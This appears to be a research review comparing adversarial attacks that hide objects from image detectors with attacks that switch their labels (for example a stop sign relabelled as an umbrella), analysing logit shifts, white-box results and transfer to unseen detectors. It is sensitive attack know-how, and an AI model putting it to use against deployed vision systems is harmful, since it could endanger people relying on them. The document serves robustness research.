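To hide the sign by lowering objectness alone, the attacker has to bring objectness below 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or 0.526. That means lowering its logit from 2.20 (an objectness of 0.90) to below 0.11, a drop of about 2.1.

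To relabel the sign with objectness held at 0.90, the attack has to raise the probability of "umbrella" above 0.5 ÷ 0.90, or 0.556. This means raising its logit from −3.89 to 0.22, or by about 4.1. The attack also has to lower the probability of "stop sign" below 0.556, which means lowering its logit from 2.94 to 0.22, or by about 2.7. If the detector reports only the best label for each box, the attack is slightly easier, because "stop sign" only has to end up below "umbrella".

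| Goal | Score to change | From | To | Logit shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Objectness | 0.90 | below 0.526 | −2.1 |
| Label switch | "Umbrella" | 0.02 | above 0.556 | +4.1 |
| Label switch | "Stop sign" | 0.95 | below 0.556 | −2.7 |

Relabelling doesn't need to change objectness, but it fails if objectness falls too far. If objectness drops to 0.70 during the attack, the probability of "umbrella" has to exceed 0.714, and its logit has to rise by 4.8 instead of 4.1. If objectness falls below 0.5, even a probability of 1.0 for "umbrella" would leave the overall score under the threshold.

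Hiding is also easier here when the threshold is strict. At 0.7, hiding this sign takes a shift of only about 1.2, while relabelling it means raising "umbrella" by about 5.1.

The difference between the two goals is smaller in SSD. Suppose an SSD box has probabilities of 0.95 for "stop sign", 0.02 for "umbrella", 0.02 for background and 0.01 for everything else, with the threshold still at 0.5. Raising the background logit by about 3.8 hides the sign, and raising the "umbrella" logit by about 3.9 relabels it. The numbers are close because background and "umbrella" start with the same probability. The attacker can also hide the sign with a smaller change, by lowering the "stop sign" logit by about 2.9 so that no class passes the threshold.

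These shifts measure how far the scores have to move, not how much the attacker has to alter the picture. To a first approximation, the most an attacker can move a logit z is

ε × Σ |∂z/∂x|, summed over all pixel values.

This sum depends on how strongly the logit responds to the pixels, which varies by score and by picture. If "umbrella" responds about twice as strongly as objectness, shifting it by 4.1 takes about the same change to the pixels as shifting objectness by 2.1. A colour picture of 416 by 416 pixels has 519,168 values, so an attacker who may change each by only 0.031, too little to see, can lower objectness by 2.1 even if the average slope is only 0.00013. The approximation gets worse as the picture changes, so the attack recalculates the gradient at every step.

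Relabelling also has to change two class logits with the same pixels. Some changes that raise the "umbrella" logit may also raise the "stop sign" logit, which limits how much the attack can use them. The table of shifts doesn't account for this limit.

### Why more outputs count as hidden

Far more combinations of scores hide a stop sign than switch its label to "umbrella". The sign is hidden whenever objectness is below 0.5, whatever the class probabilities are. At an objectness of 0.90, it is still hidden if all 80 class scores of a detector trained on COCO are below 0.556. A switch to "umbrella" requires objectness to stay high, the "stop sign" score to fall, and the score for "umbrella", rather than any of the other 78 classes, to rise above the threshold.

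Li and Shafto similarly argue that the background class should take up a large share of all possible pictures, because it covers everything that COCO's annotators did not label. Moving an object into it should therefore be easier than moving the object into one specific class. Their measurements on all five detectors agreed with this, although their attacks altered a part of the picture other than the target object.

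The argument has limits. An attacker starts from one picture and can change it only slightly, so the distance to the nearest picture with the desired output matters more than the number of such pictures. In principle, the nearest picture in which the detector labels the object "umbrella" could be closer than the nearest one in which it misses the object. Hiding an object also requires suppressing every candidate box over it, so an object with many confident candidates could be harder to hide than the calculation for one box suggests.

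### How a label switch can fail

A label switch that stops partway can hide the object. The table follows the box as the "stop sign" and "umbrella" logits move at the same rate, with objectness held at 0.90. Each score is objectness times class probability. The "stop sign" score falls below the threshold after a shift of 2.7, but the "umbrella" score doesn't pass it until 4.1, so between those shifts the detector reports neither label.

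| Shift in each class logit | "Stop sign" score | "Umbrella" score | Reported label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.02 | stop sign |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.12 | stop sign |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.26 | none |
| 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.58 | umbrella |

If the attacker runs out of steps or reaches the limit on pixel changes at a shift of 3, the detector reports nothing. A lower threshold, such as 0.3, would prevent this because at least one of the two labels always scores above 0.34 in this example. The detector would then change directly from "stop sign" to "umbrella".

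In one such disappearance, Li and Shafto tried to relabel a person in a picture by altering a separate region, and Cascade R-CNN stopped detecting the person. Their confidence threshold was 0.3, so a gap like the one in the table probably doesn't fully explain the disappearance. Cascade R-CNN has a background class in its later stages, so probability taken from "person" may have gone to background or spread over many other classes. Their class-only loss also did nothing to preserve the objectness of the first stage.

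With TOG's full loss, failed switches mostly ended differently. When Chow and colleagues targeted the least probable label, fewer than 80% of objects got it, but nearly all still had a box with some wrong label. The detectors also reported almost as many objects after the label-switch attacks as before them. We would expect both results from a loss that preserves boxes and objectness, but they don't prove that the extra terms made the difference, because Li and Shafto used other versions of the detectors and restricted which pixels the attack could change. A direct test would attack the same objects with the full loss and the class-only loss and count how each failed switch ended.

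### Choosing the target label

Once the attacker has picked an object, the hiding loss needs no further choice, but the label-switch loss also needs a target label. Chow and colleagues use two targets, "most-likely" and "least-likely", which are the wrong classes to which the detector assigns the highest and lowest probability on the clean picture.

In the worked example, "umbrella" at 0.02 could well be the most-likely target, and its logit has to rise by 4.1. A least-likely target might start at 0.0001, which has a logit of −9.21 and would have to rise by 9.4. The slope of the loss is nearly the same in both cases (−0.98 and −0.9999), so with only ten steps and a fixed limit on pixel changes, the attack is more likely to fall short with the least-likely target.

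Zhang and colleagues claim that a label switch tends to fail when the features of the new label differ greatly from those of the object. The two explanations overlap, because a detector usually gives higher probabilities to classes that resemble the object. They make this claim in their introduction, as a reason for developing a creation attack instead.

Li and Shafto tested whether a target label is easier to reach when the detector gives it a higher probability on the clean picture. They chose target labels at random and controlled for the detector's confidence in the original label. They describe the results as mixed. A higher starting probability helped the attack on RetinaNet, made no significant difference on SSD, Faster R-CNN or Cascade R-CNN, and appeared to hinder it on YOLOv3.

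The YOLOv3 result looks less strange in the full regression, which lets the effect of the starting probability vary with the detector's confidence. The coefficients are −0.202 for the logarithm of the probability and +0.363 for that logarithm times the confidence, so the overall effect is negative below a confidence of about 0.56 and positive above it. For an object detected with a confidence of 0.95, a target label with ten times the starting probability has about 39% higher odds of success. This agrees in direction with the logit example, but the advantage is modest for a tenfold difference in probability. The starting logit is evidently only part of what makes a label hard to reach, and how strongly the label's score responds to the pixels may matter as much.

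A real attacker would probably choose the label for its consequences, and that class could rank anywhere between the most-likely and least-likely targets.

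## Which attack succeeds more often when the attacker knows the model?

When Li and Shafto tried both attacks on the same objects, hiding succeeded more often on all five detectors. Their attacks were indirect, altering one object in a picture to change the detector's output for another. The comparison is less clear for direct attacks. Chow and colleagues altered whole pictures and destroyed nearly all of the detectors' accuracy with either attack, which left little difference to measure. The attacker had white-box access in all of these experiments.

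### The same objects under both attacks

Li and Shafto took their pictures from the 5,000 test images in COCO 2017. They ran each detector on the clean pictures and kept the objects it labelled correctly with confidence and IoU both at least 0.3. From each picture with two such objects that did not overlap, they randomly chose one as the target and another to alter. In one picture, altering a sandwich made YOLOv3 miss a bottle. In another, altering a sink made SSD label an oven as a microwave with a confidence of 0.96.

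Each label switch used a target label drawn at random. Each attack ran for 10, 50, 100 or 200 steps, with 4,000 attempts for every combination of detector, attack and number of steps. Both attacks used the same pictures, targets and altered objects. The step size shrank as the number of steps grew, so that a full run was just long enough to take a pixel value from black to white. Extra steps gave the attacker finer control without allowing a larger change.

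The table shows the results at 200 steps. The odds of success are successes divided by failures. The odds ratio is the odds for label switching divided by the odds for hiding, so a value below 1 means hiding succeeded more often.

| Detector | Hiding | Label switch | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 33% | 16% | 0.39 (0.35–0.43) |
| SSD | 32% | 21% | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) |
| RetinaNet | 8.2% | 2.3% | 0.27 (0.21–0.34) |
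| Faster R-CNN | 4.4% | 1.4% | 0.32 (0.23–0.43) |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.5% | 3.3% | 0.49 (0.39–0.60) |

The odds ratios come directly from Li and Shafto's regressions. Their paper shows the raw success rates only in a graph, so the percentages here are estimates. With 4,000 attempts in each group, only one pair of rates fits both the regression coefficient and its standard error.

None of the intervals comes near 1. They are approximate, because the regressions treat the two attacks as if they had used different objects, and because the same picture could appear more than once among the 4,000. Neither problem is likely to explain differences this large.

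These attacks could change the altered object's pixels to any value, so the changes could be easy to see. Li and Shafto repeated the experiment, changing each pixel value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Success rates fell slightly, but the pattern stayed the same.

Most of the rates are low because the pairs of objects were random, whereas an attacker would look for a favourable scene. Li and Shafto tested such scenes by choosing targets with a confidence below 0.5, altered objects that filled more than a quarter of the picture, and pairs separated by less than a quarter of the picture's width or height. When all three conditions were met, both attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on YOLOv3 and more than 70% on SSD. The two success rates on YOLOv3 therefore differ by at most ten percentage points, compared with about 17 for random pairs.

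The indirect method limits how far these results apply to ordinary attacks. When the attacker can't alter the stop sign, the changed pixels can affect its detection only through the detector's use of context, the parts of the picture around an object. Disturbing the context can plausibly weaken the evidence for a stop sign more easily than it can create evidence for an umbrella in the same place. If so, hiding's lead over label switching is larger in this experiment than it would be if the attacker could alter the sign itself.

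### What counted as a successful switch

Li and Shafto describe their test as whether the attack "succeeds in disrupting the target object". They do not say whether a label switch also had to produce the chosen label. One picture that they present as a success suggests that it did not, because it shows a person whom Cascade R-CNN stopped detecting during a label-switch attack.

If an attack counted as a success whenever the object lost its source label, the label-switch rates in the table are upper limits, because some of those objects would have vanished or taken on a label other than the target. The hiding rates could also include objects that only changed label, but probably fewer of them, because the hiding loss does not promote a new label. A stricter count would therefore probably widen hiding's lead.

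A loose count would also help explain why the target label's starting probability had such mixed effects in this experiment. If an attempt could count as a success without reaching the target label, that label's starting probability would matter less.

### More steps and more confident detections

More steps improved both attacks on every detector, and Li and Shafto estimate that they improved label switching more. Doubling the steps multiplied the odds of hiding an object by 1.3 to 1.5, depending on the detector, and the odds of switching its label by 1.4 to 1.7. On YOLOv3, these trends imply that the odds of switching a label were about 0.25 times the odds of hiding the object at ten steps, and 0.39 times at 200. The difference between the trends is clear on YOLOv3 and Cascade R-CNN but could be due to chance on SSD and Faster R-CNN.

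We would expect this if a label switch has to move the detector's scores further, because it would then need more steps to succeed. But Li and Shafto stopped at 200 steps because success rates levelled off after that, so an attacker could not close the gap just by running the attack for longer.

Both attacks succeeded less often when the detector's confidence in the target object was higher, and the difference was larger for label switching than for hiding. The table shows how the odds of success changed when confidence was 0.1 higher.

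| Detector | Hiding | Label switch |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | −7% | −20% |
| SSD | −10% | −15% |
| RetinaNet | −26% | −46% |
| Faster R-CNN | −19% | −32% |
| Cascade R-CNN | −12% | −22% |

The advantage of hiding an object over relabelling it therefore grows with the detector's confidence. A good detector reports a stop sign in plain view with high confidence, so the disadvantage of relabelling it is probably greater than the average odds ratios indicate.

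Confidence affected the two attacks most similarly on SSD, where both use the class loss. On YOLOv3, it hardly affected hiding, perhaps because the hiding loss there lowers objectness and does not use the class scores.

### Is background an easier destination?

Li and Shafto expected hiding to succeed more often because the background class covers more possible pictures than any one label. SSD is the best test of this explanation, because both attacks use the class loss there and differ only in the desired label. Hiding still succeeded more often, about 32% of the time compared with 21% for changing the label, so its lead can't come entirely from attacking a different part of the detector's output.

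But SSD also had the smallest gap of the five detectors. The size of the background region can't fully explain why the odds ratio was 0.58 on SSD and 0.27 on RetinaNet, since both were trained on the same 80 classes from the same dataset.

Both attacks use the class loss on RetinaNet, as they do on SSD. In SSD, raising the new label's score automatically lowers the old one's, but in RetinaNet the attack has to change each score separately. Label switching should therefore be at a greater disadvantage on RetinaNet, and it was. This suggests that success depends on the number of scores an attack has to change as well as the size of the region it is aiming for.

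Hiding led label switching by more on Faster R-CNN than on SSD. This complicates another part of Li and Shafto's reasoning, their expectation that attacks become harder as the loss gains more parts. On Faster R-CNN, the hiding loss covers both stages and the label-switch loss covers only the second, so hiding should have had a smaller lead. A likely reason for the larger lead is that the attack can hide an object at either stage, even if it fails at the other.

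Even in the SSD comparison, hiding's higher success rate could come partly from a difference in starting probabilities. A randomly chosen label usually starts with a very low probability, and background may well start higher. Li and Shafto did not compare the two.

Their SSD regression gives a rough estimate of how much this could matter. The target label's starting probability had no significant effect by itself, but its effect grew with the detector's confidence in the object. For an object detected with 0.95 confidence, a label with ten times the starting probability had about 57% higher odds of success. Hiding had about 74% higher odds of success on SSD than label switching. By this estimate, label switching could succeed as often as hiding if the target label started about 17 times as probable as a random one.

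An attacker who picks the most probable wrong class may often have such a label available. This estimate extrapolates a long way from a correlation, which a loose count of successes could have weakened. Still, the SSD result supports a narrower claim than Li and Shafto's. Background was easier to reach than a random label, but it may not be easier than the best wrong label for a given object. A direct test would pair each attempt to hide an object with an attempt to relabel it as whichever class started closest to background in probability.

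### When the attacker alters the whole picture

Chow and colleagues used TOG to attack all the objects in a picture at once, and allowed it to change every pixel slightly. They report results for six detectors, five trained on PASCAL VOC and one on COCO. Two of the YOLOv3 models differ in their backbone, the network that extracts features from the picture, and the two SSD models differ in input picture size. The table gives mAP in percent, and its last two columns cover attacks that switch labels to the most and the least likely wrong class.

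| Detector | No attack | Hiding | Most likely | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet53 | 83.43 | 0.32 | 3.15 | 2.80 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNetV1 | 71.84 | 0.36 | 2.67 | 1.60 |
| SSD300 | 76.11 | 5.54 | 2.53 | 1.44 |
| SSD512 | 79.83 | 6.23 | 2.53 | 1.20 |
| Faster R-CNN | 67.37 | 0.14 | 2.14 | 1.44 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet53 (COCO) | 54.16 | 0.41 | 5.43 | 0.76 |

Hiding lowered mAP the most on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN and the least on both SSD models. Switching a label causes false alarms, which can push mAP lower than hiding does even when both attacks succeed equally often, so the SSD scores don't necessarily contradict Li and Shafto's SSD result.

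The way Chow and colleagues calculate average precision could also exaggerate the SSD figures. They average the detector's precision at equally spaced levels of recall. The usual version has eleven levels, from 0 to 1. If they used that version, a class would score 1/11, or about 9%, if the detector's most confident box for it was correct, even if the detector missed nearly everything else. Twelve such classes out of PASCAL VOC's 20 would be enough for an mAP of 5.5%, so a few surviving objects could account for the whole reversal.

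Chow and colleagues report success rates only for switching labels, so their results don't show which attack succeeds more often. They define a success rate for hiding objects too, but report that attack's results as mAP and the number of objects detected. The number detected fell sharply at every confidence threshold they tried.

Their label-switch rates show that when the target was the least likely label, fewer than 80% of objects received it, although nearly all received some wrong label. Hiding probably succeeded more often than that on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, where it left an mAP below 0.5%. When the target was the most likely label, far fewer objects received a wrong label other than the chosen one, and the published figures do not show which attack succeeded more often.

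Neither attack took much longer than the other. On the three YOLOv3 models, hiding a picture's objects took between 0.37 and 0.78 seconds, and relabelling them took between 0.56 and 1.00 seconds. On SSD and Faster R-CNN, the times were nearly equal.

The two attacks also distorted the pictures about equally. Chow and colleagues measured distortion with structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical pictures and is meant to follow human judgement better than a simple count of pixel changes. On Faster R-CNN, the score was 0.862 after hiding and 0.872 or 0.873 after label switching. Label switching scored slightly higher on every detector, but by at most 0.011, so a much larger change to the picture does not explain hiding's low mAP on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN.

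The main problem with this comparison is that both attacks were too strong. An attacker who may change every pixel by 0.031 can defeat these detectors almost completely, whether the goal is to change an object's label or to hide it. To find out which is easier, researchers would have to lower the limit until one attack began to fail before the other. Li and Shafto's restriction to a separate object similarly weakened both attacks enough for a difference to appear.

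### When any wrong label will do

The detectors in both experiments date from 2015 to 2018. A later comparison includes newer ones but lets the attacker succeed with any wrong label. *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports attacks on nine detectors, including YOLOX, a one-stage detector from 2021, and three transformer detectors. The attacks altered thin lines along a person's outline, covering no more than 5% of the person's area, and could change those pixels to any value.

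Their hiding attack raised the detector's estimated probability that the person was background. Their relabelling attack lowered its confidence in the correct class without choosing a new class. They tested hiding on 1,000 people in COCO pictures and used the same settings, and apparently the same people, for relabelling. For some of the detectors, the table shows the share of people still found after the hiding attack and the share still found and labelled correctly after the relabelling attack.

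| Detector | After hiding | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| YOLOX | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 9.7% | 7.4% |
| Mask R-CNN with a Swin transformer backbone | 24.4% | 16.1% |
| DETR | 25.3% | 19.8% |
| Deformable DETR | 2.6% | 2.5% |

Relabelling succeeded slightly more often on seven of the nine detectors. Hiding led by one point or less on the other two, YOLOX and DAB-DETR (a later version of DETR).

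The counting rules favour relabelling. A person counts as hidden only if no box under any label overlaps them, but counts as relabelled whenever the correctly labelled box is gone. The relabelling attack therefore gets credit even when the person isn't detected at all, while the hiding attack gets none if the person is detected as a dog. The results don't show that relabelling is easier, but they also don't show the large lead that hiding had in Li and Shafto's experiment. Much of that lead may be due to requiring the relabelling attack to produce one particular label.

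The shape of the altered area affected the results far more than the attacker's goal did. When Zhang and colleagues used a square patch of the same area instead of an outline, DETR still found 94.5% of people after the hiding attack, compared with 25.3% for the outline. With the outline, switching the goal from hiding to relabelling changed DETR's result by only 5.5 points. If one study tests hiding and another tests relabelling with a differently shaped patch, the gap between their results can therefore come entirely from the shape.

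Zhang and colleagues also disagree with Li and Shafto about focal loss, the training loss that RetinaNet introduced. Li and Shafto credit it with making RetinaNet as hard to attack as the two-stage detectors. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it made DAB-DETR and Deformable DETR easier to attack than the original DETR, which uses a different loss. Neither team compared detectors that differed only in whether they were trained with focal loss, so its effect on either attack remains unclear.

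### Larger transformers and newer YOLO models

More recent studies confirm that hiding works on current detectors, but they do not cover label switching. In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025), Yahn, Tekin and colleagues attacked twelve transformer-based detectors on COCO, ranging from DETR, with about 40 million adjustable weights, to a detector based on EVA, with more than a billion.

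The AFOG attack uses the same number of steps and limit on pixel changes as TOG. It also learns an attention map, a grid of weights that strengthens the change where the detector is most sensitive and weakens it elsewhere. At each step, AFOG multiplies the change to each pixel by its weight, runs the detector on the result, and uses the gradients to update both the change and the map. Adding the map improved results by about 15% on average.

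AFOG's general version pushes a detector's output away from what it reported on the clean picture, whatever errors result. The hiding version pushes the output towards an empty list, and a third version creates false objects. Without an attack, the twelve detectors had an mAP between 42.1% and 62.9%. The general version lowered this to between 3.8% and 25.6%, and the hiding version to between 0.9% and 5.1%. The EVA detector's mAP fell from 62.1% to 4.1% under the hiding attack, so its size gave it little protection.

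Hiding lowered mAP more than the general version did on eleven of the twelve detectors, all except the smaller DETR model. It did so even though it aims only to cause misses, while the general version could also cause wrong labels and false alarms, which can also lower mAP. On DETA, another transformer detector, mAP fell to 3.7% with hiding and 25.6% with the general version.

It may be easier to push a detector toward a definite goal than merely away from the right answer. If so, a list of chosen wrong labels could work as well as an empty list, but Yahn and colleagues did not test this. Li and Shafto's indirect attacks suggest that the advantage of a definite goal depends on the setting. On Faster R-CNN, their untargeted attack disrupted about 9% of objects, twice as many as their hiding attack.

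For current YOLO models, the evidence again covers only hiding. In *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, Xu, Wang and Lu (2026) attacked YOLOv8s, a one-stage detector from 2023, on street pictures. They wanted to predict, before running the attack, how many steps it would take to hide a person. They counted a person as hidden when no "person" box matched that person any more, so a person relabelled as a dog would also count.

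Their estimate starts from the candidate box that matches the person. If s is its confidence score and τ is here the confidence threshold, the margin g = log s − log τ is above zero as long as the detector reports the person. Let b be the slope of the margin in the direction in which it falls fastest, and κ its curvature, the rate at which that slope changes. The estimated distance to the point where the person disappears is then

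r = 2g ÷ (b + √(b² − 2κg)).

With no curvature, the distance is g ÷ b. As an invented example, suppose the confidence is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.5, which makes the margin 0.54. If the slope is 0.5 and there is no curvature, the distance is about 1.08. If the curvature is −0.1, the margin falls faster as the picture changes, and the distance shrinks to 0.99. A picture with several people gets the shortest of their distances, because Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful once it hides one person.

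Xu and colleagues compared these predictions with the number of steps that two hiding attacks needed, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the pictures in the same order. For a standard gradient attack, the correlation was 0.975 on one collection of pictures and 0.922 on the other. For TOG, it was 0.607 and 0.701. They attribute the weaker result to interactions between candidate boxes, since suppressing one box can let an overlapping one through NMS. The estimate uses only one box per person, so it leaves out these interactions.

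The attack took a single step on the easiest pictures, but on the hardest it took more than a hundred or failed. If researchers tested hiding and relabelling on different objects, these differences between pictures could easily outweigh a difference between the two attacks.

Researchers could extend the same calculation to label switching, where a single change to the picture has to cross two margins, pushing the source label below the threshold and lifting the target label above it. Estimating these margins for the same objects would be an easy way to compare the two attacks on a current detector, but neither Xu and colleagues nor Yahn and colleagues measured how hard it is to reach a chosen label.

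## Do the attacks carry over to detectors the attacker cannot inspect?

An attacker without access to the victim detector's weights can compute the change on another model, called a surrogate, or adjust it by querying the victim. Hiding and label switching both become much less effective under these conditions. There is some evidence that label switching loses more effectiveness, but few studies have transferred both attacks from the same surrogate to the same victim.

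### Why a chosen label might transfer poorly

Two detectors trained on similar pictures probably recognise a stop sign by many of the same features. A change that weakens those features on the surrogate should also weaken them on the victim, which may be enough to hide the sign. Switching the label also requires raising the score of one particular wrong class. Training does little to ensure that the same changes raise a stop sign's "umbrella" score on both detectors, so a change that produces "umbrella" on the surrogate might produce "kite" on the victim, or no label at all.

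This is only a hypothesis, and a label switch could also transfer poorly because it has to move the scores further. Suppose the victim gives the earlier stop sign the same starting scores as the surrogate does, and the confidence threshold is 0.5. Each attack shifts its logits by 6 on the surrogate, which is more than either goal needs, but by only 3 on the victim.

The hiding attack then lowers the victim's objectness to 0.31, and the victim no longer reports the sign. The label switch lowers the overall score for "stop sign" to 0.44 but raises the score for "umbrella" to only 0.26, so the victim reports neither. The attempted switch therefore hides the sign, even though the push towards "umbrella" transfers just as well as the push away from "stop sign".

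A lower success rate for transferred label switches therefore doesn't confirm the hypothesis. A direct test would compare how far each logit moves on the victim with how far it moves on the surrogate. If the hypothesis is right, a smaller fraction of the shift should carry over for the target label's logit than for the source label's logit or objectness. The studies below report only the detectors' final output, so their evidence is indirect.

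### From one picture to a test set

Chow and colleagues illustrate the difference with a picture of a person and a bicycle. They computed TOG attacks on SSD300 and tried them on SSD512, which has the same design and backbone but takes larger pictures. The hiding attack still worked, and SSD512 detected nothing. The least-likely-label attack, which had made SSD300 label both objects as buses, made SSD512 detect false objects instead. The most-likely-label attack, which had made SSD300 label the person as a dog and the bicycle as a horse, failed on SSD512.

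One success on one picture is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%. On a less similar detector, YOLOv3 with a MobileNetV1 backbone, the same altered picture caused errors but did not hide the objects.

The two SSD models are also an unusually favourable pair for transfer. Chow and colleagues measured transfer over a full test set only for untargeted attacks, which succeed if the detector makes any error. An attack computed on SSD300 reduced SSD512's mAP from 79.83% to 38.79%. One computed on Faster R-CNN reduced SSD300's mAP only from 76.11% to 75.80%, although both models use a VGG16 backbone.

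Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison of hiding and label switching in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*. They computed TOG attacks on the YOLOv3 implementation that came with TOG and tested them on another YOLOv3 implementation. The table gives mAP in percent.

| Attack | Implementation attacked | Other implementation |
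|---|---|---|
| None | 78.72 | 75.84 |
| Hiding | 17.22 | 66.87 |
| Label switch, most likely | 20.53 | 70.24 |
| Label switch, least likely | 16.44 | 69.68 |

Hiding lowered mAP by 61.5 points on the first implementation and 9.0 on the second, so about 15% of the drop carried over, compared with about 10% for the two label switches. Hiding carried over better, as expected, even though the false alarms from a successful switch also lower mAP. But the difference is only about three points of mAP on one pair of models, and mAP doesn't measure how many objects vanished or received the chosen label.

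### Helper objects

Label-switch attacks can transfer better if they also change the rest of the scene. Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, reasoned that a detector would be more likely to mislabel an object as a table if there were chairs near it. Their attack, CAA, therefore also creates "helper objects" that suit the target label, either by relabeling other objects in the picture or by adding false ones.

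CAA chooses helpers based on how often pairs of classes appear together in ordinary pictures. To make the detector label a bird as a table, it might also make it label a second bird as a chair and detect another chair nearby where there is none. It sets the added chair's position and size from the average distances and sizes in the same pictures.

CAA computes the pixel changes with TOG's update on two surrogates at once, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. It minimises

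L = α₁L₁ + α₂L₂,

where L₁ and L₂ are the surrogates' losses and the weights α₁ and α₂ add up to one. It first tries the victim without helpers, then adds one helper at a time, up to five, until the victim reports the target label. This takes at most six queries.

Cai and colleagues tested CAA on 500 pictures each from the COCO and PASCAL VOC collections, using a random target label absent from the original picture. They counted an attack as successful if a box with the target label overlapped the object with an IoU above 0.3, even if the source label remained. The table shows success rates on COCO in percent, with a maximum change of 20 brightness levels out of 255, about two and a half times TOG's usual limit.

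| Victim | No helpers | Random helpers | Helpers that fit the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 13.4 | 20.6 | 20.8 |
| Libra R-CNN | 11.8 | 18.8 | 22.2 |
| FoveaBox | 22.0 | 31.4 | 35.4 |
| FreeAnchor | 28.6 | 37.2 | 40.8 |
| DETR | 8.8 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| Deformable DETR | 26.8 | 39.2 | 43.2 |

Without helpers, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time on the two surrogate detectors but only 19% of the time, on average, on the six victim detectors. A chosen label can therefore transfer, but it usually doesn't. Cai and colleagues tested only label switching, so they give no comparable rate for hiding.

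Fitting helpers raised the average on the victim detectors from 19% to 30%, but random helpers raised it to 28%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on a realistic scene. Realism mattered somewhat more on PASCAL VOC, where the average was 29% without helpers, 40% with random ones and 46% with fitting ones.

Random helpers probably worked partly because they gave the attacker more attempts. The attack without helpers seems to have had one try per picture, while the others had up to six. A fairer control would give the attack without helpers six different attempts too. *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022) gives an idea of how much extra attempts can help. With a limit of 30 brightness levels, its few-query attack succeeded on three unseen detectors an average of 31% of the time with no queries and 55% with three queries.

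The same study also reports that using context helps when the attacker makes no queries, with its own method reaching 46% and an attack that ignored context reaching 27%. But the method was designed for detectors that take context into account, so the attack that ignored context may have been at a disadvantage for reasons other than transfer.

Cai and colleagues also show how transferred switches failed without helpers. When they tried to turn a person into a bird, RetinaNet still reported a person. When they tried to turn a cow into a sofa, RetinaNet reported no object near the cow. We would expect the second failure if the change removed the evidence for "cow" on both detectors but created evidence for "sofa" only on the surrogate, or if the score for "sofa" didn't rise far enough.

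### Adjusting the mix of surrogates

CAA fixes in advance how much weight each surrogate gets in the attack, while EBAD, the attack introduced in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, adjusts these weights for each picture. EBAD computes a label switch on the surrogates, measures the resulting loss on a victim, and changes the weights before trying again. It aims to give more influence to the surrogates whose errors carry over best. EBAD requires more information than CAA does, because boxes and labels alone are not enough to calculate the victim's loss.

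Winter and colleagues tested CAA and EBAD on seven detectors under one protocol. EBAD's main advantage is that it can query the detector it is attacking, but they let it query only Faster R-CNN or YOLOv3, which were also its surrogates, and then tried the finished images on the other detectors. They also did not test EBAD with fixed surrogate weights, so their results don't show how much adjusting the weights helps.

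In this setting, the two attacks transferred about equally well. With a limit of 30, CAA reduced DETR's mAP by 55% of its original value and EBAD reduced it by 54%. EBAD led by at most 1.5 points on Mask R-CNN, YOLOX and DINO, and CAA led slightly on DETR and FCOS, although Winter and colleagues describe EBAD as the more transferable. EBAD took 17 seconds per picture, compared with 84 for CAA.

### Current detectors under one protocol

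Winter and colleagues also separated location errors from classification errors. Their location score is average precision with all classes merged into one, so a wrong label doesn't lower it. Their classification score is the share of real objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly. The table shows the percentage drop in each score, with EBAD tuned on YOLOv3 and both attacks at a limit of 30.

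| Detector | CAA, location | CAA, classification | EBAD, location | EBAD, classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (surrogate) | 52.1 | 67.8 | 19.5 | 51.0 |
| Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | 59.7 | 80.7 | 21.3 | 52.9 |
| FCOS | 24.9 | 24.1 | 16.8 | 29.2 |
| DETR | 35.2 | 28.7 | 20.1 | 34.3 |
| YOLOX | 7.7 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 10.7 |
| DINO | 2.8 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 2.8 |

The table leaves out Mask R-CNN because its published figures are identical to those for FCOS, apparently by mistake.

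Both attacks damaged the surrogates' classification more than their location, as a label switch should. This difference shrank or disappeared on the unseen detectors. EBAD lowered the classification score more than 2.5 times as much as the location score on YOLOv3, a surrogate, but only about 1.3 times as much on YOLOX, an unseen detector. The damage that carried over was therefore less specific to labels, which fits the hypothesis. The comparison is rough because a missed object lowers both scores and a false box can lower the location score.

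Another result from the same benchmark supports this. Winter and colleagues trained YOLOv3 further on ordinary PASCAL VOC pictures, then tested it on what appear to be the pictures they had already attacked using the original version. Under EBAD with a limit of 10, the classification score rose from 42.1% to 60.9%, while the location score hardly changed, from 64.7% to 65.6%. A modest change to the detector's weights therefore undid much of the damage to labels but almost none of the damage to boxes. Winter and colleagues instead attribute the result to the extra training making the detector better suited to the test pictures.

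A third attack in the benchmark, OSFD, transferred much better than either label-switch attack. It distorts the features that a network extracts from the picture, without aiming for any particular error. When computed on YOLOv3, it reduced YOLOX's mAP by 84%, compared with 11% for CAA and 12% for EBAD. It also changed the picture less visibly than CAA did, averaging 0.19 on LPIPS compared with CAA's 0.31. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look and is 0 for identical ones. Transferred attacks can therefore work on YOLOX, but OSFD differs from the label-switch attacks in too many ways to show that choosing a label caused those attacks to fail.

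DINO resisted transfer best, losing less than 5% of its mAP to the two label-switch attacks. DETR, also a transformer detector, lost more than half its mAP to the same attacks, while YOLOX, which is not a transformer, lost little. These results support a narrower claim than Winter and colleagues' conclusion that current attacks transfer poorly to transformer detectors. DETR and FCOS use the same ResNet-50 backbone as the Faster R-CNN surrogate, which may partly explain why they were more vulnerable. Similarly, the OSFD version that hurt DINO most, cutting its mAP by 40%, came from a Mask R-CNN with the same type of backbone as DINO.

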